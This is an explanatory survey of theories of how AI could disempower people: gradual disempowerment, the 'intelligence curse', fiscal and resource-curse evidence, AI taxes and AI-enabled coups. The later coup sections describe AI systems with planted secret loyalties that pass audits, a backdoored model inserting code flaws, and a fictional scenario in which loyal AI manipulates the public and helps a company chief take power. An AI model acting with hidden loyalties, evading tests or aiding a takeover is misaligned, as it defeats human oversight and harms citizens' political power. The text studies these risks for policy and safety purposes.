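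The tobacco case also shows that people can break such a loop. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and little more than a tenth do now, because research, lawsuits, taxes and advertising bans overcame the industry's influence. This took decades and relied on scientists, jurors and voters whom the tobacco companies could not replace.

Using one system to repair another can also make people more dependent on the system used for the repair. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it could prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. The critical notes argue that people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them, and that if AI earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. Kulveit replied that property rights also depend on state enforcement, so the state becomes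 more "load-bearing" either way. The notes accept that only a small fraction of people would own much capital, so ownership alone would not protect most citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and AI delegates that speak for individual people. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up income to protect its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. They say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

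### Dates, order and the point of no return

The paper's only dates come from a quotation from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 50 percent chance on people gradually ceding control to AGI in a way that ends in human extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's estimate, and the paper's argument would hold even if he were wrong by decades.

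The word "gradual" can mislead. A commenter on *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up post by Kulveit, pointed out that it suggests many decades, while the process might take anything from a few months to several years. The difference matters for voters because a three-year process might include no American presidential elections, while thirty years would include at least seven.

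Kulveit and colleagues don't say which system would fail first. They allow that the economy, culture and the state may drift at different rates, and argue that trouble in one would spread to the others. Many of their examples start with companies and their money, which suggests that the economy leads, but the argument doesn't require it. A government could automate its police while most people still had jobs. People who lost their wages before the police were automated would have a better chance of resisting than people who lost them afterwards.

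*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) calls the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", but lists the tipping points as a question for future research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which surviving people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. More automation alone doesn't establish either condition. People who do little of the work but can still vote to tax AI, and see the tax collected, are not permanently disempowered under this standard.

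### Whether people would notice in time

A slow process should give people time to react. The critical notes contrast gradual disempowerment with a coup or an AI takeover, where the danger may become clear only when it is too late. People could watch gradual disempowerment happen, learn how it works and use AI to help them respond. If it threatened everyone with destitution, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

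Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing a problem is not enough if the companies that gain from it are also shaping public opinion and policy. Kulveit's follow-up post adds the "shell game", in which each specialist expects the solution to come from someone else's field. For example, an economist might trust the government to redistribute income, while a political scientist trusts the economy to keep people employed. One commenter asked for detailed scenarios to test these hopes, such as a description of the state in five years. The paper has many small examples but no such scenario, so it is hard to judge at which step the public would fail to act.

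The notes also ask why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power. Their writer expects some people to stay in charge, and finds the account much more convincing as a description of how most people, rather than everyone, could lose influence. Ordinary citizens may lose about as much influence either way.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that even a government that wanted to respond might respond to the wrong things. AI systems that select information to hold attention would favour sudden, emotional events, so a government might rush money to a collapsing industry and ignore the slow loss of people who understand the economy. As this kept happening, the government's experts would leave or move to emergency work, until nobody could challenge the AI's recommendations.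 Officials would then be unable to update the values that earlier officials had built into the AI.

Sahoo models gradual disempowerment as a decline in human decision-making capacity, meaning institutions' ability to question and change what AI recommends. In the model, capacity falls each year by 8 percent times the share of decisions that AI makes, plus 9 percent if people don't use their skills. If AI makes every decision, capacity falls by 17 percent a year and halves in about four years. In the simulations, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. Remedies such as a formal right to challenge AI decisions only delay it.

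This point appears in every simulation, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the result is robust. But the published equation has no term for hiring, training or rebuilding, so capacity can never rise. Whatever the rates, steady delegation will eventually push capacity below any threshold. The irreversibility that the model is meant to demonstrate is therefore already built into the equation.

The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and equates this with a fall from 86 to 52 percent of the federal budget. But the whole budget in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was closer to 5 percent. It is still plausible that governments neglect slow problems, but the paper gives little reason to think they could not recover.

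### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that people would fight back. The criticism is aimed at both Kulveit's group and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has a related theory of accumulative risk. In her account, many smaller harms from AI, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, gradually weaken society until some event triggers its collapse. The scenario from Kulveit's group doesn't require a collapse, since institutions could keep running smoothly after people had lost control of them.

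Jedlička argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster and hardly anybody organises against it. Yet the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI, and other opponents of AI have tried hunger strikes and poisoning training data. The professionals AI threatens may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

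People can also act on a prediction before it comes true. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. The outcome would differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions are very different, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as global and uniform as the paper suggests.

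Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, and they expect AI to help governments prevent it. But this expectation applies only once AI runs much of the security forces, so it doesn't explain why the public would stay quiet in the years before.

One explanation is that people may have little to complain about in those years. If wages rise before they collapse and relative disempowerment is comfortable, people will have the least reason to resist when they are most able to. This explanation holds only if AI affects most workers at about the same time. If translators and programmers lost their incomes years before electricians did, some people would be angry early on, though perhaps too few to win.

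Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Threshing machines came back after the Swing Riots, but the rioters may have helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, because the government had reason to fear crowds.

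## The intelligence curse: states and firms that no longer need workers

Governments look after people partly because they depend on the taxes people pay. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, that AI could remove this reason, along with employers' reason to look after workers. They compare AGI to oil because it takes enormous sums to develop, a few companies and states would control it, and whoever controlled it could grow rich without anyone else's work. They call the result the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists see in some oil and mining countries.

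### How companies would empty from the bottom

Drago and Laine imagine the head of a large company in 2030 who can buy an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. Most bosses would stop hiring graduates rather than fire everyone at once, because new systems have glitches and mass layoffs look bad. The number of junior employees would then shrink each year as people leave or are promoted.

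Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement. Each time a better system comes out, the hiring freeze moves up a layer. Layoffs begin when a recession or a bad quarter gives managers an excuse. Middle managers lose their jobs next, until only the top executives are left, directing AI agents. A few boards might then replace the chief executive too. Drago and Laine admit this last stage is their most speculative, and think judgement and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead for years.

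"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that office work will be automated first, because robots lag behind software. Regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process, but a company that kept its workers would have to compete with cheaper rivals. Early figures on young workers in jobs exposed to AI are consistent with the first stage of this process, though hiring can slow for other reasons.

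A hiring freeze is also hard for workers to resist, because hardly anybody loses a job and graduates who were never hired cannot strike. By the time layoffs reach unionized workers with contracts, the company needs far fewer of them.

### Money that buys results without people

Rich people today cannot easily buy good work, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to sell their labour. Investors therefore have to bet on founders who have ideas but no money, and some of those founders get rich. If a company can make as many copies of its best AI researcher as it can afford chips to run, investors no longer need the founders. A fund could start hundreds of companies staffed entirely by AI. Income would move from labour to capital, and people without capital would lose the usual way of acquiring it.

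At best, Drago and Laine expect something like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone is comfortable and nobody moves up in society. At worst, they expect a permanent aristocracy, or even human extinction. They doubt that governments would choose to redistribute the wealth, because the historian Walter Scheidel found in *The Great Leveler* that large falls in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague. But people can have a decent income in a very unequal country, and governments such as Bismarck's have provided one in peacetime.

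The essays cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance that wages fall below what people need to live on at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. Drago and Laine treat the loss of most people's livelihood as the default, so they are a good deal more certain than Barnett.

### Why states would stop investing in people

Drago and Laine argue that powerful people look after everyone else because ordinary people bring in money, as taxpayers and workers, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that taxes wages gains from schools, roads and honest courts, because citizens who earn more pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies offered free meals and laundry for a similar reason, since their programmers could easily leave.

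If the state's revenue came from AI, spending on schools would no longer pay for itself. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay them. Landlords and energy companies would do well, because AI needs land and power, while café chains would lose their customers. A government that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind countries that did not.

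The financial motive is only one of the two, though. Governments in rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who bring in little revenue. If they do so because pensioners vote, citizens without work could also protect themselves by voting. If they do so because today's workers expect pensions of their own, the spending may end once there are few workers left.

Drago and Laine reply that culture and institutions matter, but that incentives outweigh them in the long run. They borrow an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a few warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. The example supports the claim that people have more say when they are needed, but such changes took a very long time, so it is weak evidence that a modern democracy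 would give way to these incentives in a few years.

In an earlier essay, Drago expected the curse to begin once AI that is better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at most work was widely available, and the outcome to be settled one to five years later. He listed this timeline as an assumption and did not derive it.

In their 2025 series, Drago and Laine estimate that AI would need almost seven years to do month-long software tasks reliably. They use a trend from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete, and assume that this length doubles every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute puts the doubling time for the same measure of reliability at about four months, which would cut the wait to roughly four years.

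### A worked example of the tax base

Suppose a country has a GDP of 100. Workers earn 60 of it and owners of capital 40, so the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) is 60 percent. The government takes a third of wages and a quarter of capital income. AI then triples GDP and cuts the labour share to 10 percent, while tax rates stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
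| GDP | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Capital income | 40 | 270 |
| Tax on wages | 20 | 10 |
| Tax on capital income | 10 | 67.5 |
| Total revenue | 30 | 77.5 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 67% | 13% |

Suppose a school programme costs 1.5 a year and raises all wages by a tenth. Before AI, it brings in an extra 2 in tax and pays for itself. After AI, it brings in only 1 and loses money. A government that cared only about revenue would close the programme, even though it could afford it far more easily than before.

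But the government could also replace every lost wage. Its revenue has risen by 47.5 and workers have lost 30, so it would still have 17.5 more than it started with. The government in this example loses its financial motive to invest in people, but the example doesn't specify who decides the budget. If voters still do, they could end up better off.

Raising the tax on wages would not restore the old dependence. Irwin, Wu and Barez, who wrote *Position*, the paper in favour of a tax on AI, quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from wages as a share of GDP:

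(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable wage base shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46 percent of GDP at a labour share of 60 percent, and under 10 percent of GDP at a labour share of 10 percent.

In the example, government revenue would fall if GDP rose by less than about 16 percent while the labour share dropped to 10 percent. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents a model of the European Union in which automation raises output by 12 percent, yet the deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of output, mostly because income moves to capital, which governments tax more lightly than labour. The deficit grows further if foreigners own the new capital.

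Governments may also collect less than a quarter of capital income. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing someone, and governments collect far less on the profit made when an AI agent takes over the job. If the government in the example collected only a tenth of capital income, it would raise 37 from an economy three times the size, and workers would still supply 27 percent of that revenue. The government would depend on workers more than if it collected a quarter, but it would have much less to give them.

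### What oil has done to other countries

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle took the oil money.

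The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, think rulers of oil states share the oil money when they fear revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos, for example, came to power during a rebellion. Their view fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which elites pay poor people who can threaten them.

Drago and Laine don't think citizens could rely on the threat of revolt to make rulers keep buying them off once AI replaces their labor. The ruler would still have no financial reason to invest in them and could go back to repression at any time, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. The objection about surveillance and drones is the strongest. Oman's rulers have kept the welfare state going for decades, so buying people off can be fairly stable as long as the threat of revolt is real.

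The token-tax paper *Position* is too sweeping when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Most Saudis and Omanis are not destitute, but they have little say over their governments. Oil money can therefore leave people comfortable but without much political leverage.

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether the resource curse exists. Martin (2010), in *An oil purse is a curse, of course?*, writes that Sachs and Warner found slower growth in countries with more resources, and that later studies found less democracy there. Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that hundreds of books and articles have also linked oil to weak bureaucracies and civil war.

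However, bad government can itself make a country depend on oil by scaring off other industries. In the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*, a longtime believer in the curse reports having second thoughts after reading a 2009 paper by Alexeev and Conrad, which found that resource wealth went with higher growth on average and had no consistent effect on institutions. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over very long periods instead of comparing them with one another, and did not find that oil made them more authoritarian.

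Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the damage depends on the state collecting the money itself. Income from AI goes to private companies first, and those companies may be in another country. The United States might come to resemble an oil state, but a country with no AI industry could lose its wage taxes without gaining any revenue from AI.

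### Democracies that were there before the money

Most oil states were not strong democracies when they found oil, whereas rich countries would enter the age of AGI with elections, courts and a free press. Such institutions seem to matter a great deal. *Institutions and place* (Orihuela, 2017) describes a growing consensus that natural resources have mixed effects and that institutions are central to the outcome. Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline.

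Cabrales and Hauk, in *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, come closest to testing the claim that windfalls stop states from investing in people. They find that more natural resources go with less human capital (education and skills) where political institutions are bad, but with more where institutions are good. If AI income works the same way, a well-run democracy might spend more on its people.

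Drago and Laine treat Norway's case as a miracle. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, honest civil service when it found oil in the 1960s. It put the proceeds in a national fund now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Drago and Laine warn that few countries have institutions that good, and that freedom has declined around the world for nineteen years in a row.

Norway tells us less than it seems to about how a democracy would fare after AGI. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of state revenue, so the government still needs its taxpayers, and it still conscripts soldiers. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil, but it was never a democracy. No established democracy has drawn nearly all of its revenue from sources other than its people.

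*Survival of the Fattest* (The American Interest, 2007) warns that oil could damage existing democracies too. Venezuela held competitive elections for decades with the help of oil money, and then Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, used that money to entrench himself. In the working-paper version of their study, Cabrales and Hauk (2008) suggest that resources can do this by reducing political turnover. An incumbent with a windfall can reward supporters without raising taxes, so elections can continue but become harder for the opposition to win.

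### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine think good institutions alone would not hold, so they want people to stay economically useful for as long as possible. Their programme has three parts.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, "avert" means using defensive technology, such as DNA order screening and AI tools that rewrite insecure software, to prevent disasters like engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that a disaster would lead governments to put all AI under one authority, and that nobody would then be able to take control back. It therefore opposes both a single national AI project and a global pause.

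"Diffuse" means spreading AI widely. In the short run, companies should build tools that make workers better at their jobs instead of agents that replace them. Later, everyone would have an AI aligned to them personally. The AI would earn money using the person's judgement and local knowledge, and the state would tax the person's income. Governments should also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

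The plan is weakest once AI has better judgement than its user. The user would then contribute only legal ownership, and the income would be a dividend that the law could take away. Whether owning such an asset protects anyone is also disputed. Drago and Laine concede that augmenting people is not a permanent fix, but say that buying time is worthwhile. Drago may have a commercial interest in this part of the plan, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company with a privacy-preserving approach to AI (Future of Life Institute, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*, 2025).

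"Democratize" covers campaign-finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures fast enough to keep up with a government equipped with AI. It also includes a public fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and pays citizens directly. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill along these lines in June 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), it would take half the stock of every AI company with receipts of at least $200 million and pay out 5 percent of the fund's value each year. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion, so the annual payout would be $350 billion. That is about $1,000 per American per year, not per month as in the headline, and few people could live on it.

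### Taxing AI before governments lose the motive

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez argue that governments should pass a law taxing AI use while they still depend on their citizens enough to want one. The tax could start later, once AI brings transformative economic growth, and phase in gradually. They propose a token tax. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes, and AI companies usually bill by the token. With a 10 percent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government ten cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, so Greece or Argentina would get revenue without having AI companies of its own.

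Companies could cheat by under-reporting tokens. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the count. If that failed, companies would face a standard charge for each type of model, an idea taken from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model from the inside. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the provider checks or the standard charges, and that companies running their own models could escape the system.

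*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* lists Dave Friedman's four objections to token taxes. First, tokens are an accounting unit and don't measure value. Second, companies design the software that counts tokens, so they can lower the count. Third, token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, which would soon make a fixed charge per token either crushing or trivial. Fourth, taxing domestic providers helps foreign ones. Taxing a percentage of the bill, and collecting it where the customer is, largely solves the last two problems. The tax would still raise less as prices fell, unless use grew as quickly.

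The larger problem is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales of AI between businesses, because taxing companies' inputs distorts investment. A company that replaced 10,000 clerks with AI would therefore pay no token tax on the work the clerks used to do, and the government would still lose the taxes on their wages. Other taxes would reach that company more directly. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists many, including taxes on data-centre property and electricity, and buildings are harder to move abroad than software. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that taxes on AI companies themselves would lead to widespread use of tax havens unless countries cooperate.

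American politicians have begun to act on the idea. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is behind a bill that would tax tokens to fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Casar argues that the tax would raise more money as AI use and layoffs increased, even before AI companies made a profit. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* is sympathetic to such plans but calls them a long shot while Republicans control the federal government.

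Even if a token tax passed early, a legislature that no longer needed its citizens could repeal it or spend the money on something else. The poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model distrust promises of money for the same reason, and hold out for the vote. The tax would also make the state depend on AI for revenue, which Drago and Laine regard as the sign that the curse is taking hold. It could keep people fed after their jobs are gone, but only as long as they could still vote out a government that tried to end the payments.

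## AI-enabled coups: power taken once soldiers and officials can be replaced

A law that supports people without jobs protects them only while voters can throw out a government that repeals it. Voters can do that only if officials count the ballots honestly and soldiers let the winner take office. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could let one person or a small group seize a country without help from officials or soldiers, even in an established democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the paper for Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that studies the transition to AGI. Unlike gradual disempowerment or the intelligence curse, an AI-enabled coup requires someone to seize power deliberately.

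The coups in this scenario require AI far better than anything that existed in 2025. It would outdo the best human experts at weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. Many researchers and company leaders thought in 2025 that such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Why rulers have needed people who can refuse

Even dictators rely on others. In an April 2025 interview with Davidson, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who can't collect Russia's taxes or hold the army's guns himself. The people who do these things for him might refuse, or back a rival who would treat them better. Davidson thinks China's leaders work hard to keep people happy for the same reason.

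Coup plotters also depend on other people, because they need some units to act and the rest to stay out of the way. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, hardly any of them in mature democracies. Forethought thinks soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who expects his colleagues to report him is unlikely to propose a coup to them. This explanation fits Ingesson and colleagues' finding that conscription did not make democracies safer from coups.

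A coup can also fail after the plotters take power. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (August 2025), Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that had to hand power back because many parts of society were dissatisfied and would not cooperate, and the soldiers could not run the country alone. Davidson argues that this refusal would have mattered much less if AI could have done the work of those who refused.

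### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought names three risk factors. The simplest, which it calls singular loyalty, is that the AI systems replacing an institution's staff openly obey only its leader. Forethought expects many people to oppose this and to insist that AI in government and the army follow the law. But a president who is commander-in-chief has a reasonable argument for demanding that military robots obey him. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do when the president's order conflicts with the law, and in a war people may deploy the robots before they have a good answer.

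Armies already expect equipment to follow orders, and the person who gives an order is responsible for its legality. It has not mattered much that tanks can't refuse to fire on a crowd, because their crews can. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the purpose of the American Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids one.

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve everyone while working for one person. Forethought worries most about company leaders, because each generation of a company's AI helps to build the next. A loyalty planted early could pass from system to system and reach the armed forces years later.

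There is some evidence that such hidden behaviour is possible. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Davidson says that current models are not clever enough to hide an agenda well and that thorough testing would probably expose it. He expects later systems to be much better at hiding, though the tools for catching them should improve too.

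Exclusive access means a few people have far stronger AI than anyone else. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult set of science questions. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise, and fewer people inside each company to have full access. Companies have good safety reasons to restrict dangerous capabilities, as some were doing with hacking tools by 2026, but a chief executive can demand an exemption.

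Building a leading model today takes hundreds of people, any of whom could notice something wrong and report it. Once AI does the research, a chief executive may not need them. Davidson estimates that a leader who diverted one percent of a company's computing power could have AI doing the work of a million very capable people planning how to seize power. That figure is a guess about future systems, but even a much smaller number would be more advisers than any past plotter had.

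### What each route to power needs from ordinary people

One of the three routes Davidson describes is a military coup, in which the plotter takes control of the state's existing armed forces. Today this requires soldiers who will act and a public that eventually goes along. If robots have replaced enough soldiers, the plotter needs only to control the robots, through open loyalty, secret loyalty or hacking. Crowds would also lose much of their power. Human soldiers are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, so a new ruler who depends on them has to be careful, while one with robots that follow any order would not have to worry that they might refuse.

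Someone could instead build a new armed force. This has always been slow and hard to hide, because it takes many workers and any of them could reveal the plan. In a Forethought scenario, a company that has replaced its employees and runs its factories with robots starts making weapons in them when the government tries to break it up. Such a company would still need customers and investors while it grew, but it would not need recruits.

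A coup by a small group with a few automated factories relies on the strongest assumptions about technology. Davidson acknowledges that it depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at everything.

An elected leader who dismantles the checks on his own power needs ordinary people much more, because he has to win elections first. Davidson's examples are Venezuela under Hugo Chávez and Hungary under Viktor Orbán. Such leaders usually have strong popular support, and they have an excuse for each step, such as protecting public order when they close a newspaper. AI could help them by causing job losses that make voters angry with the existing system, and by running better campaigns for whoever controls the best models.

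AI could also enforce laws that governments now lack the staff to enforce, and a leader could use this power against opponents. Loyal AI would not delay orders, leak them or resign, as civil servants can.

Davidson thinks this route would be slow in the United States. Amending the Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and only about a third of senators face election every two years. Voters would therefore have several chances to stop it. He suspects a leader in a hurry would use the powers already gained to automate the army carelessly, and then finish with a military coup.

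### Losing the army and the vote while still employed

The intelligence curse starts with job losses, but in a coup the public could lose its coercive and political leverage first, while nearly everyone still had a job. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, less than one percent of its workforce, so replacing all of them with machines would barely change the unemployment rate. Forethought doesn't think a plotter would need to replace them all, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

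Workers could still strike. Davidson agrees that if only the army had been automated, a coup in the United States would cause uproar and the country would grind to a halt. He argues that the coup might succeed anyway, because robots would fire on protesters and AI could do the strikers' jobs. But if AI can do the strikers' jobs, workers have already lost their economic leverage or are about to. If the coup came before AI could run hospitals and power stations, the new ruler would still need millions of people to turn up for work.

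Being needed might not be enough to protect people, however, because they have leverage only if they can withhold their work. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that people would have more reason to keep working if resistance looked hopeless. Davidson added that drones could follow individuals and make sure they worked. Leopold II needed the people of the Congo to gather his rubber, but the Force Publique could compel them to do it. Forcing people to run a hospital well is much harder than forcing them to collect rubber, though, so a ruler in a modern economy would probably have to offer them something.

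Forethought thinks the new ruler could then depend on people even less if AI replaced the remaining workers and officials, and even the allies who had helped with the coup. Lock-in would be most likely at this point, since neither a strike nor a mutiny could do much damage. Forethought says such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely.

### A company chief who takes power quietly

Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes a coup that nobody sees. The AI Futures Project published it as a variation on AI 2027, one of whose endings puts a small committee in charge. Kastner assumes that AI ends up with the goals its developers intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its CEO wants power and takes the opportunity.

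In July 2027 the chief of OpenBrain, a fictional company, expects the government to take control of his work. AI already does most of the company's research. In August he tells an AI assistant, which never refuses him, to make the company's future systems secretly loyal to him. He needs only a few submissive employees, who give him extra access, believing that he is investigating spies.

Later that year the government sets up an oversight committee on which the chief has only one vote, but the committee gets its advice from AI that is loyal to him. In early 2028 the government merges the rival American projects into his. The other chiefs are suspicious and get permission to test his AI, but it is now capable enough to pass their tests. Officials dismiss their complaints as envy.

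AI spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces only in late 2028, more than a year after the chief took control of it. Until then, the public loses nothing it would notice. Americans vote in the 2028 election as usual, and a politician close to the chief wins and makes him an adviser. Congress and the presidency survive as a façade, and people gradually accept that the chief decides everything. They also get new medicines and many cheap goods, so few have much to complain about.

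In this story, rival companies see the danger and try to stop it, but the public stays calm, which is harder to explain. Kastner attributes the calm to the AI, which writes the chief's speeches, favours him on social media and times each revelation to cause as little outcry as possible. A reader who commented on the story guessed, without much confidence, that such manipulation would raise the chief's chances of becoming dictator at most about tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

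Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a company chief uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. Kastner calls the story one of a few that seem about equally likely. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a figure he describes as "very made up". He reasoned that an executive would have to do something extreme and the plan would have to work, and that a 40 percent chance of each would give 16 percent. He then wondered whether to go higher, because a president might also attempt a coup. These figures show that people who study the risk don't consider it negligible, but none of them rests on data.

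### Who would have to adopt the safeguards

Automation would remove the check that soldiers and officials provide when they can refuse to take part in a coup, and Forethought's proposals are meant to restore it. Some would make AI systems refuse to help, and others would keep enough people informed and in positions of authority to stop a plot.

| Risk | Main safeguards | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
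| AI that obeys only the leader | Train AI to follow the law; spread command of military AI among several people | AI companies, governments, armed forces |
| Secret loyalties | Independent audits with access to models and training data; AI from several companies in the military | AI companies, outside auditors, governments as buyers |
| Exclusive access | Disclose what internal models can do; share strong capabilities with employees, auditors and legislators of all main parties; avoid a single national AI project | AI companies, governments, legislatures |

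Many of these safeguards depend on company chiefs and heads of state, the people most likely to attempt a coup. Forethought replies that one person can't remove them all alone. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself. Many leaders might also seize power only if it were easy, so a safeguard can work even if a determined plotter could get around it. Even powerful people have a reason to want protection from a coup, since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to attempt one.

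The last argument is good for now, but it weakens as the likely winner becomes clear. The argument about contracts is also doubtful, because Davidson himself says a few competing companies might be in a weak position to refuse a president who demanded AI without restrictions. A legislature could make refusal easier by writing the restrictions into law. Kastner thinks a concerned government could prevent an insider from making AI loyal to himself, and that this would be considerably easier than ensuring that AI has no harmful goals of its own.

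Forethought tentatively suggests that a country could forbid its fully autonomous weapons to fire on its own citizens, and have human soldiers deal with any human rebellion. Of the proposed safeguards, this is the closest to what protects citizens today, because a government facing mass protests would still have to ask people to shoot.

AI soldiers trained to obey the law could also prevent political change that depends on breaking it, a drawback that Forethought's report barely discusses. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, noted that the American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and asked whether perfectly lawful machines would make countries too stable. Davidson thought the concern was fair but had no settled answer. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the British elite extended the vote because it feared revolution. An army that never broke the law would protect voters from a coup,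 but it would also have protected the unreformed Parliament from people who wanted the vote.

### Rivals, cautious armies and disobedient AI

If several companies had AI of similar quality, each could keep the others in check. Davidson largely accepts this. He told AXRP that two independent companies would give much of the protection, since each company's AI could search the other's for secret loyalties, and one could have the power to shut down robots that the other controlled. The scenario in which a company's chief takes power therefore needs that company to have a commanding lead. Forethought argues that a small lead could become a large one once AI does AI research, because the first company to automate its research would speed up the most. A government might also merge the companies for security reasons.

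Competition between companies makes a coup by a company chief much harder but does little to prevent one by a head of state. Opposition parties, courts and newspapers could all have excellent AI and use it to find out what the head of state was doing, but they could not install it in robots that the government owns.

Armed forces are also cautious about adopting AI, and Congress has a large say in what the American military buys. Davidson expects people to see the danger and raise the alarm. But he argues that competition with China, or an actual war, could make the military hurry, and that worries about coups would seem theoretical next to a foreign threat. Slow adoption also does not protect against a loyalty that someone hid in the AI years before the military bought it.

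He is less sure that the head of a company could make this work. A future military would probably run on hundreds of AI systems and kinds of equipment, which people or other AI would check for flaws, and controlling all of them from one place might be too difficult. A president would not face this problem because he could work in the open, so slow adoption helps against a president only if legislators use the time to settle who commands the machines.

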